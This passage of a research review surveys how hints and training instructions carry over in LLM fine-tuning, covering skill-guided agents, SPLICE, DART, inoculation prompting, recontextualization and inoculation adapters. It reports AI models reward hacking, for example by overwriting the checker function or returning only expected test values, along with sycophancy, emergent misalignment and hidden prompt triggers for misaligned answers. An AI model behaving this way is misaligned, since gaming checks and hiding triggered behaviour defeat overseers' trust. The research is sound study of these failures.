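The "kept" and "removed" columns compare masking a hint with removing it on identical runs, which none of the skill studies described so far did cleanly. Removing the skill raised success by 3.8 to 8.0 points, a gain that was statistically significant on ALFWorld and ARC but not on WebShop. However, agents trained this way referred to absent guidance in 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs, while those trained with the skill kept as a masked hint almost never did.

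The gap in success was much larger, at 11.0 to 28.8 points, when they trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights while the original weights stay fixed. Most of the difference came from the runs with the skill kept, which improved little on the untrained model in several settings. Liu and colleagues suggest that LoRA limits generalisation from prompts with the skill to prompts without it. Training with the skill removed does not require this generalisation.

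This result is the opposite of the one in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, where masking hints worked better than removing them. But that experiment used reinforcement learning, which also learns from failures, whereas here every run in the training data was successful.

Training on skill-guided runs also had a lasting benefit. On ALFWorld, the 4B model reached 54.7% after training on 773 of its own successful runs without the skill. Training on the same number of skill-guided runs gave 71.5% with the skill kept and 82.5% with it removed. The skill-guided runs may have included harder tasks, which could explain some of the benefit.

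### Names of strategies and claims about instructions

The percentages for references combine two of the three outcomes. The audit counted both explicit claims, such as "the instructions say", and bare names of strategies that appear only in the skill, such as "Destination First Policy". An agent that uses such a name repeats the hint's wording but doesn't necessarily claim that anyone gave it instructions.

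Liu and colleagues had a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, separate explicit claims about guidance from strategy names. After training with the skill removed, the 4B and 9B models made explicit claims at rates of 4.0% and 5.1% on ALFWorld, 16.8% and 2.8% on WebShop, and 13.5% and 34.8% on ARC. So most of the references on ALFWorld were strategy names, while on ARC the agents did cite guidance that wasn't there. In every setting, training with the skill removed still produced more explicit claims than training with it kept.

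The original audits look reliable. The auditor was another language model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which judged each output twice, and a third time if the first two judgments disagreed. People agreed with 255 of 260 passages it had flagged. GPT-6.1 Sol checked 1,245 test runs that the auditor had passed and found five that people confirmed as misses.

### Finding the references and masking them

Auditing every run with a large model is expensive, so Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier to find the sentences. For each target token $y_t$, it uses the difference

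$$\Delta_t=\log\pi_0(y_t\mid c^+,y_{<t})-\log\pi_0(y_t\mid c^-,y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $c^+$ is the context with the skill and $c^-$ is the same context without it. A large $\Delta_t$ means that the token depended heavily on the skill. This is the token-level version of the hint reliance that HiLL uses to choose its hints.

A token can depend on the skill without referring to it. For the toy token "60", $\Delta_t$ is $\log(0.90/0.05)$, or about 2.9, yet "60" is the step that the model was supposed to learn from the hint. The classifier therefore also uses the model's internal vectors, averaged over the sentence, because they carry information about what the sentence means. It combines them with the sentence's average $\Delta_t$ and with the highest average $\Delta_t$ over any four consecutive tokens, which helps short phrases such as "according to the skill"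 stand out.

Without the internal vectors, the classifier for the 4B model found only 29% of the references in the ALFWorld training runs. On ARC it found 91%, but more than 95% of the sentences it selected were false alarms. Searching for words such as "guide" and "instruction" also worked poorly, especially on WebShop, where the task is a shopping instruction.

The method masks each sentence that the classifier selects but leaves it in the context. For the 4B model, this masked only 0.08% to 1.21% of the target tokens. Across both models, it cut references at test time by 72.5% to 94.6%. The weakest result was on ARC with the 9B model, where the classifier missed about 30% of the references in the training runs.

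A control run on WebShop shows that the choice of tokens to mask matters. Masking the same number of randomly chosen sentences left references in 49.4% of the 4B model's test runs, compared with 46.0% with no mask and 3.4% with the targeted mask.

Liu and colleagues also tried reducing the weight of the selected sentences instead of masking them. They multiplied each token's loss by the ratio of its probability without the skill to its probability with it, keeping the multiplier between 0.25 and 1. This left references in 28.4% of the 4B model's WebShop runs. OC-GRPO uses the same ratio to reduce the weight of text that depends on a hint, so it might also leave some references, although it sets no minimum and trains on rewards.

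Success with the targeted mask was between 0.2 and 3.5 points higher than without it, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Based on the confidence intervals, the mask is unlikely to lower success by more than about 4 points. The intervals account only for variation from the choice of test tasks, because each setting had a single training run.

Later reinforcement learning didn't remove most of the references. After 60 updates of GRPO without skills, the agents trained with the skill removed succeeded more often, but they still made references at 69% to 86% of their earlier rate. The reward depends only on completing the task, so a run that cites an imaginary guide and succeeds gets full credit. The agents that had never learned to make the references ended with a reference rate of 5.2% or less.

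Reinforcement learning without the deleted-skill runs produced few or no references. On ALFWorld, the 4B model trained with plain GRPO reached 92.0% with no references, and Liu and colleagues' version of SKILL0, which withdraws skills during training, reached 81.0% with references in 2.9% of runs. Plain GRPO beat fine-tuning on the skill-guided runs but took more than four times as long. Masked fine-tuning followed by GRPO gave the best result, 96.4%.

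### Students that write their own hints

*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) uses the hints as training targets. Its method, SPLICE, involves three models. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempts a problem, a tutor from the Gemini 2.5 family compares the attempt with a reference solution, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student is then trained on the finished text.

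When the tutor rejects a solution, it cuts the reasoning back to the last useful paragraph and inserts a hint, and the larger Qwen model continues from there. The first hints give the next goal. If the model stays stuck, the hints become more detailed, and the most detailed ones work out the single step it needs. The tutor rewrites each hint to sound like the model's own thoughts. Most hints begin with a statement that the reasoning isn't finished, followed by something to check and a few questions.

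SPLICE produced accepted solutions to 2,130 of 2,500 competition problems, 1,362 of them with at least one hint. The student learned to write the whole text, including the hints. Hint tokens made up about 4% of the training tokens, but the untrained student assigned them such low probability that they accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the initial loss.

Mahdavi and colleagues trained the same student on five sets of data and tested it without a tutor. The AIME scores are percentages over 90 problems. The proof scores are out of 7, averaged over 32 attempts at each of 45 olympiad problems, and the next column is the number of those 1,440 attempts that scored at least 6. "Self-hints" is the share of proof attempts in which the student wrote a hint-like passage unprompted.

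| Training data | Examples | AIME | Mean proof score | Proofs scoring at least 6 | Self-hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited attempts | 2,500 | 60.6 | 0.97 | 20 | 0% |
| Correct unedited attempts | 768 | 59.9 | 1.04 | 29 | 0% |
| SPLICE-NF, all accepted texts | 2,130 | 61.5 | 1.21 | 25 | 30.6% |
| SPLICE | 2,009 | 64.4 | 1.15 | 41 | 30.5% |
| SPLICE-HC | 1,790 | 64.2 | 1.14 | 45 | 23.1% |

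The three SPLICE versions differ only in which texts they include. SPLICE drops texts with defects such as damage from automatic shortening. SPLICE-HC also drops 219 texts in which the tutor gave its strongest hints without any progress. None of the three versions masks the hints, so comparing SPLICE with SPLICE-HC shows the effect of filtering the data, not of a loss mask.

Students trained on unedited attempts never wrote a self-hint, so the habit came from the spliced texts. Mahdavi and colleagues asked whether self-hints were just a habit of phrasing or marked points where the student was choosing between approaches. They counted the tokens per thousand where the student's next-token entropy exceeded 2 nats, the entropy of an even choice between about seven tokens. The table gives these counts for text written by the SPLICE student, with entropy computed under the model before and after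 training.

| Part of the text | High-entropy tokens per 1,000, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| Self-hint | 10.7 | 12.5 |
| Up to three paragraphs after a self-hint | 17.3 | 35.0 |

Training made the student more certain in ordinary text and less certain around self-hints, especially just after them. The self-hints themselves became very predictable, with their average loss falling from 0.258 to 0.059 nats per token. Mahdavi and colleagues interpret a self-hint as a stock phrase that opens a period of exploration. The measurements fit this interpretation, but the untrained model was also less certain in those places, so part of the pattern comes from where the self-hints occur.

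They also argue that the student isn't reciting the tutor, because its loss on the tutor's hints is still 1.771 nats per token after training. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model usually gives high probability to text it sampled itself. The student would therefore have a lower loss on its own hints than on the tutor's even if it had copied some of the tutor's phrases.

SPLICE improved on the unedited attempts by 3.9 points on AIME before rounding (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 6.9) and by 0.17 on the mean proof score (0.09 to 0.27). Against the correct unedited attempts, the gain in mean proof score was 0.11, and its confidence interval just includes zero. The proofs were still poor, averaging 1.15 out of 7.

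The number of self-hints doesn't track these gains. Compared with SPLICE students, SPLICE-NF students wrote self-hints as often but gained only about 1 point on AIME, and SPLICE-HC students wrote fewer but scored almost the same. The SPLICE student's proof attempts averaged 1.48 with a self-hint and 1.00 without one, but the difference was only 0.16 between attempts at the same problem. The overall gap was larger because self-hints were more common on problems that the student could partly solve.

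### Code calls without a prompt to use code

A model can also act on a hint after it is removed. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, trained reasoning models to run Python code during their reasoning. The models never did this before training. Even reinforcement learning with a prompt that asked for code had almost no effect on their reasoning, although it could affect the final answer.

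The method, DART, first samples two ordinary attempts at a mathematics problem. It then inserts one of six hints, such as "maybe using python here is a good idea", at places where a clause has just ended and the model's entropy is high. Each hint ends with the marker that opens a block of Python code, so the model has to continue with code. An interpreter runs the code, and the model continues from the result. Repeating this three times, with two continuations each time, gives a tree of eight rollouts.

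Each branch $s$ gets the advantage

$$A(s)=\big(r(s)-r(\text{root})\big)+\big(r(s)-r(\text{parent})\big),$$

where $r$ is the share of completed rollouts below that point with a correct answer. Suppose an ordinary attempt fails, but both continuations after an inserted hint succeed, and three of the eight rollouts succeed overall. The branches with code then have $r(s)=1$, their parent has $r=2/3$ and the root has $r=3/8$, so their advantage is about +0.96. The ordinary continuation gets about −1.04.

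Li and colleagues don't say outright whether the hint tokens are targets, but their formulas suggest that they are. The new branch begins with the hint, every token in a branch inherits the branch's advantage, and the loss sums over all the tokens. The only exception they mention is the interpreter's output, which is masked. On this reading, the branch in the example trains the model to write the hint and open a code block on its own.

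Without hints, the 4-billion-parameter model went from making no code calls to making an average of 10.68 per AIME 2024 problem. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions unlike the training problems, it made 3.81 calls per question.

The model's text also sometimes resembled the hints. In one sample, it wrote "maybe I can use Python to verify the calculations" before a calculation, which is close to the supplied wording but adapted to the problem. In another, it said it would use the Python shell to check some intersections. Li and colleagues print only three such samples and don't count how often the wording recurs, so DART offers much stronger evidence that the model adopted a strategy than that it repeated the wording.

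The table compares the 4B model's results on AIME 2024 under several kinds of training.

| Training | Pass@1 | Code calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning without code | 69.2 | 0 |
| UTIR, a reward for early code | 70.6 | 10.1 |
| START | 44.3 | 13.3 |
| DART | 73.5 | 10.7 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from reinforcement learning, since the version without code gained 17 of DART's 21 points. DART beat that version by 4.0 points on AIME 2025 and 1.1 on GPQA-Diamond. With an 8B model, UTIR beat DART on both AIME tests, although Li and colleagues describe their own method as the best.

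START, an earlier method from a different group, uses the same six hints. It inserts them into the model's reasoning, keeps the attempts that call a tool and reach the right answer, and fine-tunes the model on them. Li and colleagues reimplemented START because the original code wasn't public. Their START model called code more often than DART's model but scored 7.9 points below the untrained model. The 8B version made 15.1 calls per problem, and its score fell by 28.3 points.

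In a START sample, the model wrote the opening of a hint almost word for word, then a code block containing only comments, which returned nothing. It had learned the hint's wording and how to open a code block, but it got no help from the tool. The poor result may be due to the training settings, since fine-tuning used a learning rate 1,000 times higher than reinforcement learning did. START also used a different model, so these figures are weak evidence about START.

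### From text to causes

Of these three studies, only Liu and colleagues' changes whether a type of text is a training target and then measures both how often the model writes that text and how often it succeeds. Masking the references made most of them disappear and left success about the same, so the agents didn't need to write them to benefit from the skill. In one ALFWorld task, the agent trained without the mask cited "the skills" before going to a desk to look for a lamp, and the agent trained with the mask went to the same desk without citing anything.

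An agent that has learned a procedure from a skill can follow it without mentioning the skill, so a reader can't tell from the response alone whether the agent learned the procedure that way or already knew it. A phrase such as "according to the guidance" also doesn't prove that the missing skill caused the action that follows, because a model's stated reasons can differ from the computation that produced its answer.

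Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether self-hints caused any of SPLICE's gains, and that they haven't trained a student with the hint tokens masked. If such a student kept the gains but stopped writing self-hints, the gains would have to come from something else, such as the reasoning that followed the hints. If it lost the gains, that would be evidence that learning to write the hints matters, though the experiment would still have to rule out other effects of changing the loss.

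The same experiment with DART would be a sharper test of back-generalization. With the hints masked, the loss would still train the model to write useful code after "maybe using python here is a good idea", but no loss on an inserted hint would train it to write that sentence or open the code block. If the model still called code often without hints, that would mean the habit had carried over through the shared weights. Li and colleagues don't report this experiment, so their 10.68 calls may only show that the model learned to write the hints itself.

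## Training instructions that keep a behaviour from persisting

Developers who train with hints want the hinted behaviour to persist without the hint, whereas inoculation prompting is meant to keep a behaviour from persisting. When the training responses show an unwanted trait, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for that trait. When prompted without the instruction after training, the model shows the trait less often than a model trained on the same responses with ordinary prompts. Two groups published the method under the same name in October 2025.

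### Learning one of two traits

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems after rewriting every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals when it answered general questions from a different dataset. Next, they trained a new model on the same answers with "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. When tested without that instruction, the new model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the training instruction was to capitalise instead, the model answered in Spanish but almost never in capitals.

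The method also worked when the two traits appeared in separate examples. After training on answers, half in Spanish and half in French, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When only the Spanish examples carried an instruction to speak Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues repeated the first experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of its responses that showed exactly one of the two traits, under two test prompts.

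| Instruction during training | English capitals, "You are a helpful assistant" | Ordinary Spanish, same prompt | English capitals, "Be concise" added | Ordinary Spanish, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Speak Spanish | 35 | 4 | 75 | 0 |
| Use capitals | 0 | 100 | 0 | 96 |

Spanish and capitals appeared only together in the training answers, yet each model separated them. The separation was nearly perfect for capitals. For Spanish, it depended on the test prompt, and with the plainer prompt 61% of responses showed both traits or neither.

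In the Qwen experiments, the loss covered only the assistant's responses, so the instruction was a masked hint. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and don't state which tokens the loss covered in that case.

They also tried the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad habit starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They produced it with three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) and unpopular tastes in subjects such as art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misaligned answers for all three datasets, over three training runs each. The models kept their narrow habits, such as writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest that these habits remained because the instruction described the broad misalignment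 and not the narrow habit.

Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled one of their working instructions but didn't mention flaws in the code. It gave no protection, so a change of prompt between training and testing doesn't explain the reduction. Small differences in wording also mattered. Instructions containing the word "malicious" brought misalignment close to zero, while "You are evil" was much less effective.

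### Flawed data in four tasks

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn a useful skill from flawed data while the instruction suppresses the flaw. They fine-tuned models on four tasks, usually with at least five training runs per condition.

| Task | Model | Flaw in the training responses | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
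| Python problems | Qwen2-7B base | code that returns only the value the visible test expects | more correct solutions and less hacking than ordinary training; two of four instructions beat the untrained model |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B Instruct | higher ratings whenever a review mentions ambience | the best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Greatest common divisors | Gemma 2B Instruct | always agreeing with the user, who is always right in training | most instructions asserting that the user is right reduced agreement with wrong answers |
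| Replies to Reddit posts | Qwen2-7B base | persuasive but toxic replies | four of five instructions reduced harassment |

The Python result is the most striking because every training solution was a hack. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these solutions. On the divisor task, most of the successful instructions slightly lowered accuracy.

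They compared inoculation with a simpler method that leaves the training prompts unchanged and adds a safety instruction at test time, such as a request for a general solution. Inoculation did better in all four tasks, although a few instructions failed. Unrelated training instructions, such as a ban on writing C#, did much worse than requests for the flaw. They say that only the response tokens were targets in the divisor task, but don't specify the targets for the other three.

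The instructions could suppress a very specific behaviour. On the divisor task, asking the model to praise the user during training reduced praise in later responses, but the model still agreed with wrong answers. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced that agreement, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

### Leaving little to learn

Both groups offer a similar explanation. If the instruction already makes the model likely to show the trait, the training responses are more probable, and fitting them requires less change to the model's default behaviour. The arithmetic of supervised fine-tuning supports this, because the loss pushes up the raw score of each target token in proportion to one minus its probability. In the earlier toy example, "60" has a probability of 0.05 without the hint and 0.90 with it, so the hint reduces the push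 from 0.95 to 0.10.

Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by giving a neutral phrase a meaning. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to speak German after "You are Alice" and Spanish after "You are Bob". They then trained it on German responses only. When the prompts in this second stage said "You are a helpful assistant", the model began to speak German even as Bob. When they said "You are Alice", it continued to speak Spanish as Bob, just as it did after training with an explicit instruction to speak German. Without the first stage, "You are Alice" didn't stop German from spreading, so the phrase worked only once the model associated it with German. But a similar experiment with capitals gave a weaker effect, so a learned association isn't always enough.

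Wichers and colleagues express the idea as an equation. Let $T(M,C)$ be how strongly model $M$ shows a trait in context $C$. The untrained model is $M_0$, the ordinary context is $C_0$, and the context with the instruction is $C_s$. They assume that training continues until the trait reaches the level $T^*$ found in the training data. Training with the instruction therefore changes the trait by $T^*-T(M_0,C_s)$ in that context. A factor $k$ gives the share of this change that carries over to the ordinary context. For the model $M_s$ trained with the instruction,

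$$T(M_s,C_0)=T(M_0,C_0)+k\,\big[T^*-T(M_0,C_s)\big].$$

Suppose an unwanted trait has a level of 5 out of 100 in the untrained model and 80 in the training data. Ordinary training would raise it to 80. If an instruction elicits a level of 70 before training, only 10 points are left to learn. With $k=0.8$, the trait rises by $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ points in the ordinary context, to 13.

A wanted trait in the same data might start at 20 and be at 90 in the training responses. If the instruction doesn't affect this trait, training raises it to $20+0.8\times70=76$. But if the instruction also elicits the trait at 60, training raises it only to $20+0.8\times30=44$. A good inoculation prompt therefore elicits the unwanted trait strongly and the wanted one as little as possible.

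When Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief responses, a training instruction to be brief suppressed almost all the brevity but left most of the playfulness. When they trained it on empathetic, playful responses, an instruction to be playful suppressed the empathy too, because playful responses tend to be empathetic.

They also measured eight traits in each of four training runs and found that $k$ was usually close to 1 and somewhat lower for large changes. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the training responses and scored the traits, so $k$ may differ for other models and less superficial traits.

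### Predicting which instructions will work

According to the equation, instructions that elicit more of the trait before training should suppress more of it afterwards. Wichers and colleagues tested this across their instructions, including neutral and unrelated ones, and found correlations of 0.90 for restaurant reviews, 0.69 for Reddit replies and 0.57 for the divisor task. For Python problems with Mixtral, another instruction-tuned model, they report 0.57 in the text but 0.60 in a figure. Developers can therefore discard weak instructions before training. On the divisor task, every instruction that worked as an inoculation had increased agreement with the user before training.

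Some instructions worked without visibly eliciting the behaviour, though. None of the instructions made Qwen2-7B base hack the tests before training, yet training with them greatly reduced its hacking. With Mixtral, a worked example of a hack in the prompt was effective even though it elicited no hacking. These instructions could still have made hacks more likely without any appearing in the samples.

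An experiment by Tan and colleagues on preferences also fits poorly with the simple account. They had GPT-4.1 generate lists of numbers under an instruction to love owls, then fine-tuned another copy of the model on the lists. When asked about its favourite animal, the copy answered "owl" more often after training, with the rate rising from about 10% to 25%. Including an instruction to love owls during fine-tuning prevented this rise. An instruction to hate owls also prevented it, but an instruction to love birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the training mainly made the word "owl" more prominent, so any instruction mentioning owls could account for the pattern in the data.

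### Traits that return under related prompts

Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models can be more prone to a trait than untrained ones in some contexts, which suggests that inoculation does not work only by leaving nothing to learn. Their inoculated insecure-code models rarely gave misaligned answers without a system prompt, but the prompt "You are evil" easily elicited them. "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also elicited them to some extent, although neither prompt appeared in training or called for misalignment.

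Betley and colleagues had earlier found that models trained on insecure code didn't become broadly misaligned if the training prompts requested the code for educational purposes. Tan and colleagues tested such models with the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" and got misaligned answers a small fraction of the time. Before this training, the model gave no misaligned answers with the same prompt, so the training must have caused a change that the usual test didn't detect.

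The model had therefore learned to show the trait under certain conditions, so a low score on ordinary prompts understates the risk of inoculation. Wichers and colleagues also found that inoculation made two of their six models more likely to follow requests for unwanted behaviour. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B base, hacked tests on request more often than the same model trained without inoculation, and complied more with harmful requests in general.

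Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined these unintended triggers more systematically in *Inoculation Adapters*. Instead of an instruction, they use an adapter, a small set of added weights that makes the model show the unwanted trait. They train this adapter first, freeze it, and attach it while a second adapter learns the actual task. They then deploy only the second adapter. As with an instruction, the trait is already present during training, so the second adapter has less of it to learn.

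In three setups where inoculation prompting had created such triggers, they asked each model 48 questions, 40 times each, under different types of system prompt. Models inoculated with a prompt showed the unwanted trait under some that should have been harmless:

- the opposite of the training instruction, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant"
- an unrelated instruction with the same sentence structure
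- a benign sentence that used some of the same words
- a role related to the training data, such as working in an adventure sports shop

Models trained with the basic inoculation adapter showed no new triggers in these tests. An automated search for harmful prompts found none either, although Riché and colleagues treat this as weak evidence. Two versions with gates, which control how strongly the adapters act on each token, kept more of the wanted trait. But one had weak triggers in one setup, and the other had clear triggers in two setups.

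### Traits that prompts elicit poorly

An adapter can also introduce a trait that no prompt would elicit. Riché and colleagues trained one model to answer in French encrypted with a letter-shifting cipher, which it couldn't use on request. They wanted it to learn French but not the cipher. In a second setup, the unwanted trait was hate speech, which the model refused to write even with a training instruction to do so. In a third, they tried to suppress sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in a base model that followed instructions unreliably.

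Prompts were among the weakest methods in all three setups. They neither prevented the model from learning the cipher nor suppressed the hate speech, whereas all three types of adapter did both. Only the adapters reduced sycophancy in the base model, and only partly. These results fit the explanation based on elicitation better than Qwen2-7B's hacking results do.

The adapter has to be trained on the relevant trait. Replacing it with random weights of the same size gave about the same result as ordinary training. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait reduced both the wanted and unwanted traits in several setups, but it suppressed the unwanted one much less than the proper adapter did. Riché and colleagues suggest that some of what the model learned came to depend on the unrelated adapter being present.

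This also makes inoculation prompting harder to interpret. As Riché and colleagues note, Riché and Warncke (2026) had argued that any fixed training prompt can tie traits to its features, even traits it doesn't describe. Part of the apparent suppression may then come from testing the model under a different prompt. The placebo and unrelated instructions show that changing the prompt alone doesn't produce the full effect, but they don't rule out that it produces some of it.

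Across nine setups, the adapters had the best average trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, but the confidence intervals were too wide to show how large their advantage over the best alternatives was.

### Writing under one prompt and training under another

Inoculation adds an instruction to existing responses. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) did the reverse in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They asked GPT-4o-mini to solve coding problems under a system prompt that encouraged it to hack the tests, kept only the honest solutions, and fine-tuned on them with the prompt removed. They call this recontextualization and describe it as a form of context distillation.

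The model hacked more after training than before, although none of the solutions it was trained on contained a hack. Azarbal and colleagues sampled ten solutions per problem, chose ones without hacks and filtered the resulting dataset again. The final dataset had 146 examples, so they could inspect many of them by hand, and they removed two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed.

The reasoning that preceded the honest answers helps explain the result. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test case as incorrect. These texts were also training targets, so the model became more likely to think about the tests without the prompt, which could sometimes lead it to hack them.

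They also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. Training on the solutions may both teach a model to consider hacks and show it honest answers, and the second effect could outweigh the first in a model that already considers hacks often. Every model still hacked more after training with the prompt removed than after standard training, which kept it. The transfer between different models also suggests that the cause isn't only a hidden statistical signal that works between copies of the same model, which may explain the owl result.

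One reader suggested masking the reasoning tokens or fine-tuning on the answers alone, and guessed that most of the increase in hacking would disappear. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that answer-only training would be a valuable test. They predicted that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and by 70% for the other models. If masking the reasoning removed the increase, the hacking tendency would come mainly from the reasoning the model had learned to write; otherwise, the answers themselves would have to contain some trace of the deleted prompt.

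### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

Both of the original inoculation studies used only supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses, so an instruction that asks for hacking also changes the training data. If the instruction makes the model hack successfully in every rollout of a GRPO group, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A weaker instruction that raises the number of successful hacks from zero to a few would give the model hacks to learn from. So an instruction may protect the model if it elicits the trait almost every time, but help the model discover the trait if it does so only sometimes.

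*Steering RL Training*, a study of ways to prevent reward hacking, tested inoculation in this setting. It trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite the function that checked its answer. The model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time before training, and hacked about 79% of the time after 200 steps of GRPO without intervention. Training with a system prompt that encouraged hacking, then testing without it, gave modest protection that varied greatly between runs. Some models rarely hacked without the prompt, while others had almost completely learned to hack. Of the prompts tested, the one that protected best also reduced coding performance most.

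The same study has a result similar to that of the experiment with honest solutions. In some runs, a perfect monitor removed every successful hack from the update, but the finished models still hacked 0.9% of the time, and attempts to overwrite the function became more common during training. Filtering out an unwanted result doesn't necessarily stop training from reinforcing the behaviour that leads to it.

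This kind of instruction, called inoculation, has looked more effective in a larger model. Riché and colleagues cite a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% during production reinforcement learning. That figure measures the broader misalignment caused by hacking, so it isn't directly comparable with the hacking rates for Qwen3-4B.

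Inoculation can also be applied in reinforcement learning by sampling responses without the instruction and adding it only for the update, which avoids encouraging the model to explore hacks. Wichers and colleagues proposed a version of this but didn't run it. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal and others, 2025) uses different prompts at the two stages, according to Wichers and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues report that it found inoculation effective against unwanted ways of earning reward. None of the three reinforcement learning studies clearly compares keeping the instruction for both stages with changing the prompt for the update.

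### Why hints can carry over when these instructions don't

| Instruction or hint present when the response was written | Present in the update | Example | Behaviour without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | inoculation on existing data | mostly suppressed |
| Yes | No | recontextualization of honest solutions | persists |
| Yes | Yes | masked hints; inoculation throughout reinforcement learning | varies |

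Hint studies and inoculation studies seem to contradict each other partly because they use different baselines. Researchers test inoculation by training on the same responses with and without the instruction. They usually test hints by comparing training with hints to training without them, but without hints the model produces different responses, and often none of them succeed.

Liu, He and colleagues trained a 4B model on ALFWorld runs made with written skills. Keeping the skill in the training prompt lowered the model's unaided success by 11 points compared with deleting it, which is the comparison used for inoculation. Studies of hints instead compare against training on runs made without the skill, and against that baseline the same training produced a lasting gain of 16.8 points.

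These results came from supervised fine-tuning, so hints can have a lasting effect without reinforcement learning. The production study suggests that an instruction can also limit a trait's spread during reinforcement learning. The training method may affect the size of these effects, but it doesn't explain why hints can have a lasting effect while instructions can limit a trait's spread.

Initial elicitation explains more. If a model almost never solves a problem alone but solves it half the time with a hint, and training raises the hinted success rate to 0.9, then the unaided rate rises by $0.4k$ in the equation from Wichers and colleagues. In Kakkar and colleagues' database experiment, training with tools added 1.95 points with the tools and 0.45 without them, which gives an estimated $k$ of about 0.23 for a reasoning aid. With that value, the unaided rate rises by about 0.09. This is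 a small share of the improvement, but plain GRPO might have achieved almost nothing on the same problem. The estimate is rough because it rests on a gain of only a few questions.

For simple traits such as brevity, $k$ was close to 1, so nearly all the change from training carried over to other prompts. But training changed the model little when the instruction had already elicited the trait. This also suggests that inoculation works by reducing how much the model learns, not by keeping the learning tied to the training prompt. The triggers found by Tan and Riché complicate this account for emergent misalignment, where some of the learning clearly did become tied to the prompt.

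Researchers also choose inoculation prompts and hints by opposite criteria. A good inoculation prompt elicits the trait about as strongly as the training responses show it. HiLL favours hints under which some rollouts succeed and others fail, so the model still has something to learn.

A hint usually explains only part of a response, too. In the toy example, "Split 17" makes "60" likely, but the model still has to add 60 and 42. If hints work like inoculation, the addition should carry over to prompts without the hint better than the decision to split 17 does, just as the Spanish instruction let capitals carry over while suppressing Spanish. This could help explain why the model in Setlur and colleagues' experiment improved on the plain problem while moving away from the theorem in its prefixes. But none of these studies measured transfer separately for the parts of a response that a hint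 explains and the parts it doesn't.

The prompt used in the update has the most consistent effect in the supervised experiments. When the responses were the same, training without the instruction left more of the behaviour in place for languages, test hacking and household tasks. The evidence from reinforcement learning is less clear. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* reports lower scores when the hints were removed, but these could be due to the missing importance correction as well as a difference in what the model retained.

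## Fine-tuning on text the model reads but is not trained to write

Inoculation changes how much a model learns from the responses it is trained to write. The model can also learn something about the masked text, which it only reads. Suppose a masked passage describes an author's childhood. After training, the model may be able to reproduce the passage from its opening words, use it to answer questions about the childhood while the passage is in context, or know the content and answer the same questions when the passage is absent. A developer who trains with a masked hint wants the model to know what the hint taught, but the masked loss directly rewards only using the hint while it is present.

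### Recognising toxic text without writing it

Developers often delete toxic text from a model's pretraining data, the large body of text on which it first learns to predict tokens. The model then gets little practice at recognising such text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, propose keeping the text in the context and changing the loss. (They are not the group behind *Beyond Gain*.) Their method, SLUNG, labels each token as high-risk or low-risk. A low-risk token contributes the usual $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. In the masked variant, a high-risk token contributes nothing. In the unlikelihood variant it contributes

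$$-\log(1-p),$$

which is about 2.30 at $p=0.90$ and 0.05 at $p=0.05$. Training therefore pushes hardest against the high-risk tokens that the model was most likely to write.

Training the model to predict later tokens can also teach it to understand the masked ones. Suppose a Reddit comment contains an insult whose tokens are masked from the loss, and the reply is "There's no need for that". The model can predict the reply better if its internal vectors for the insult encode that it was hostile. Gradients from the reply flow back through those vectors, as they do with a masked hint. If the rest of the document were just as predictable without the insult, training would not push the model to encode the hostility.

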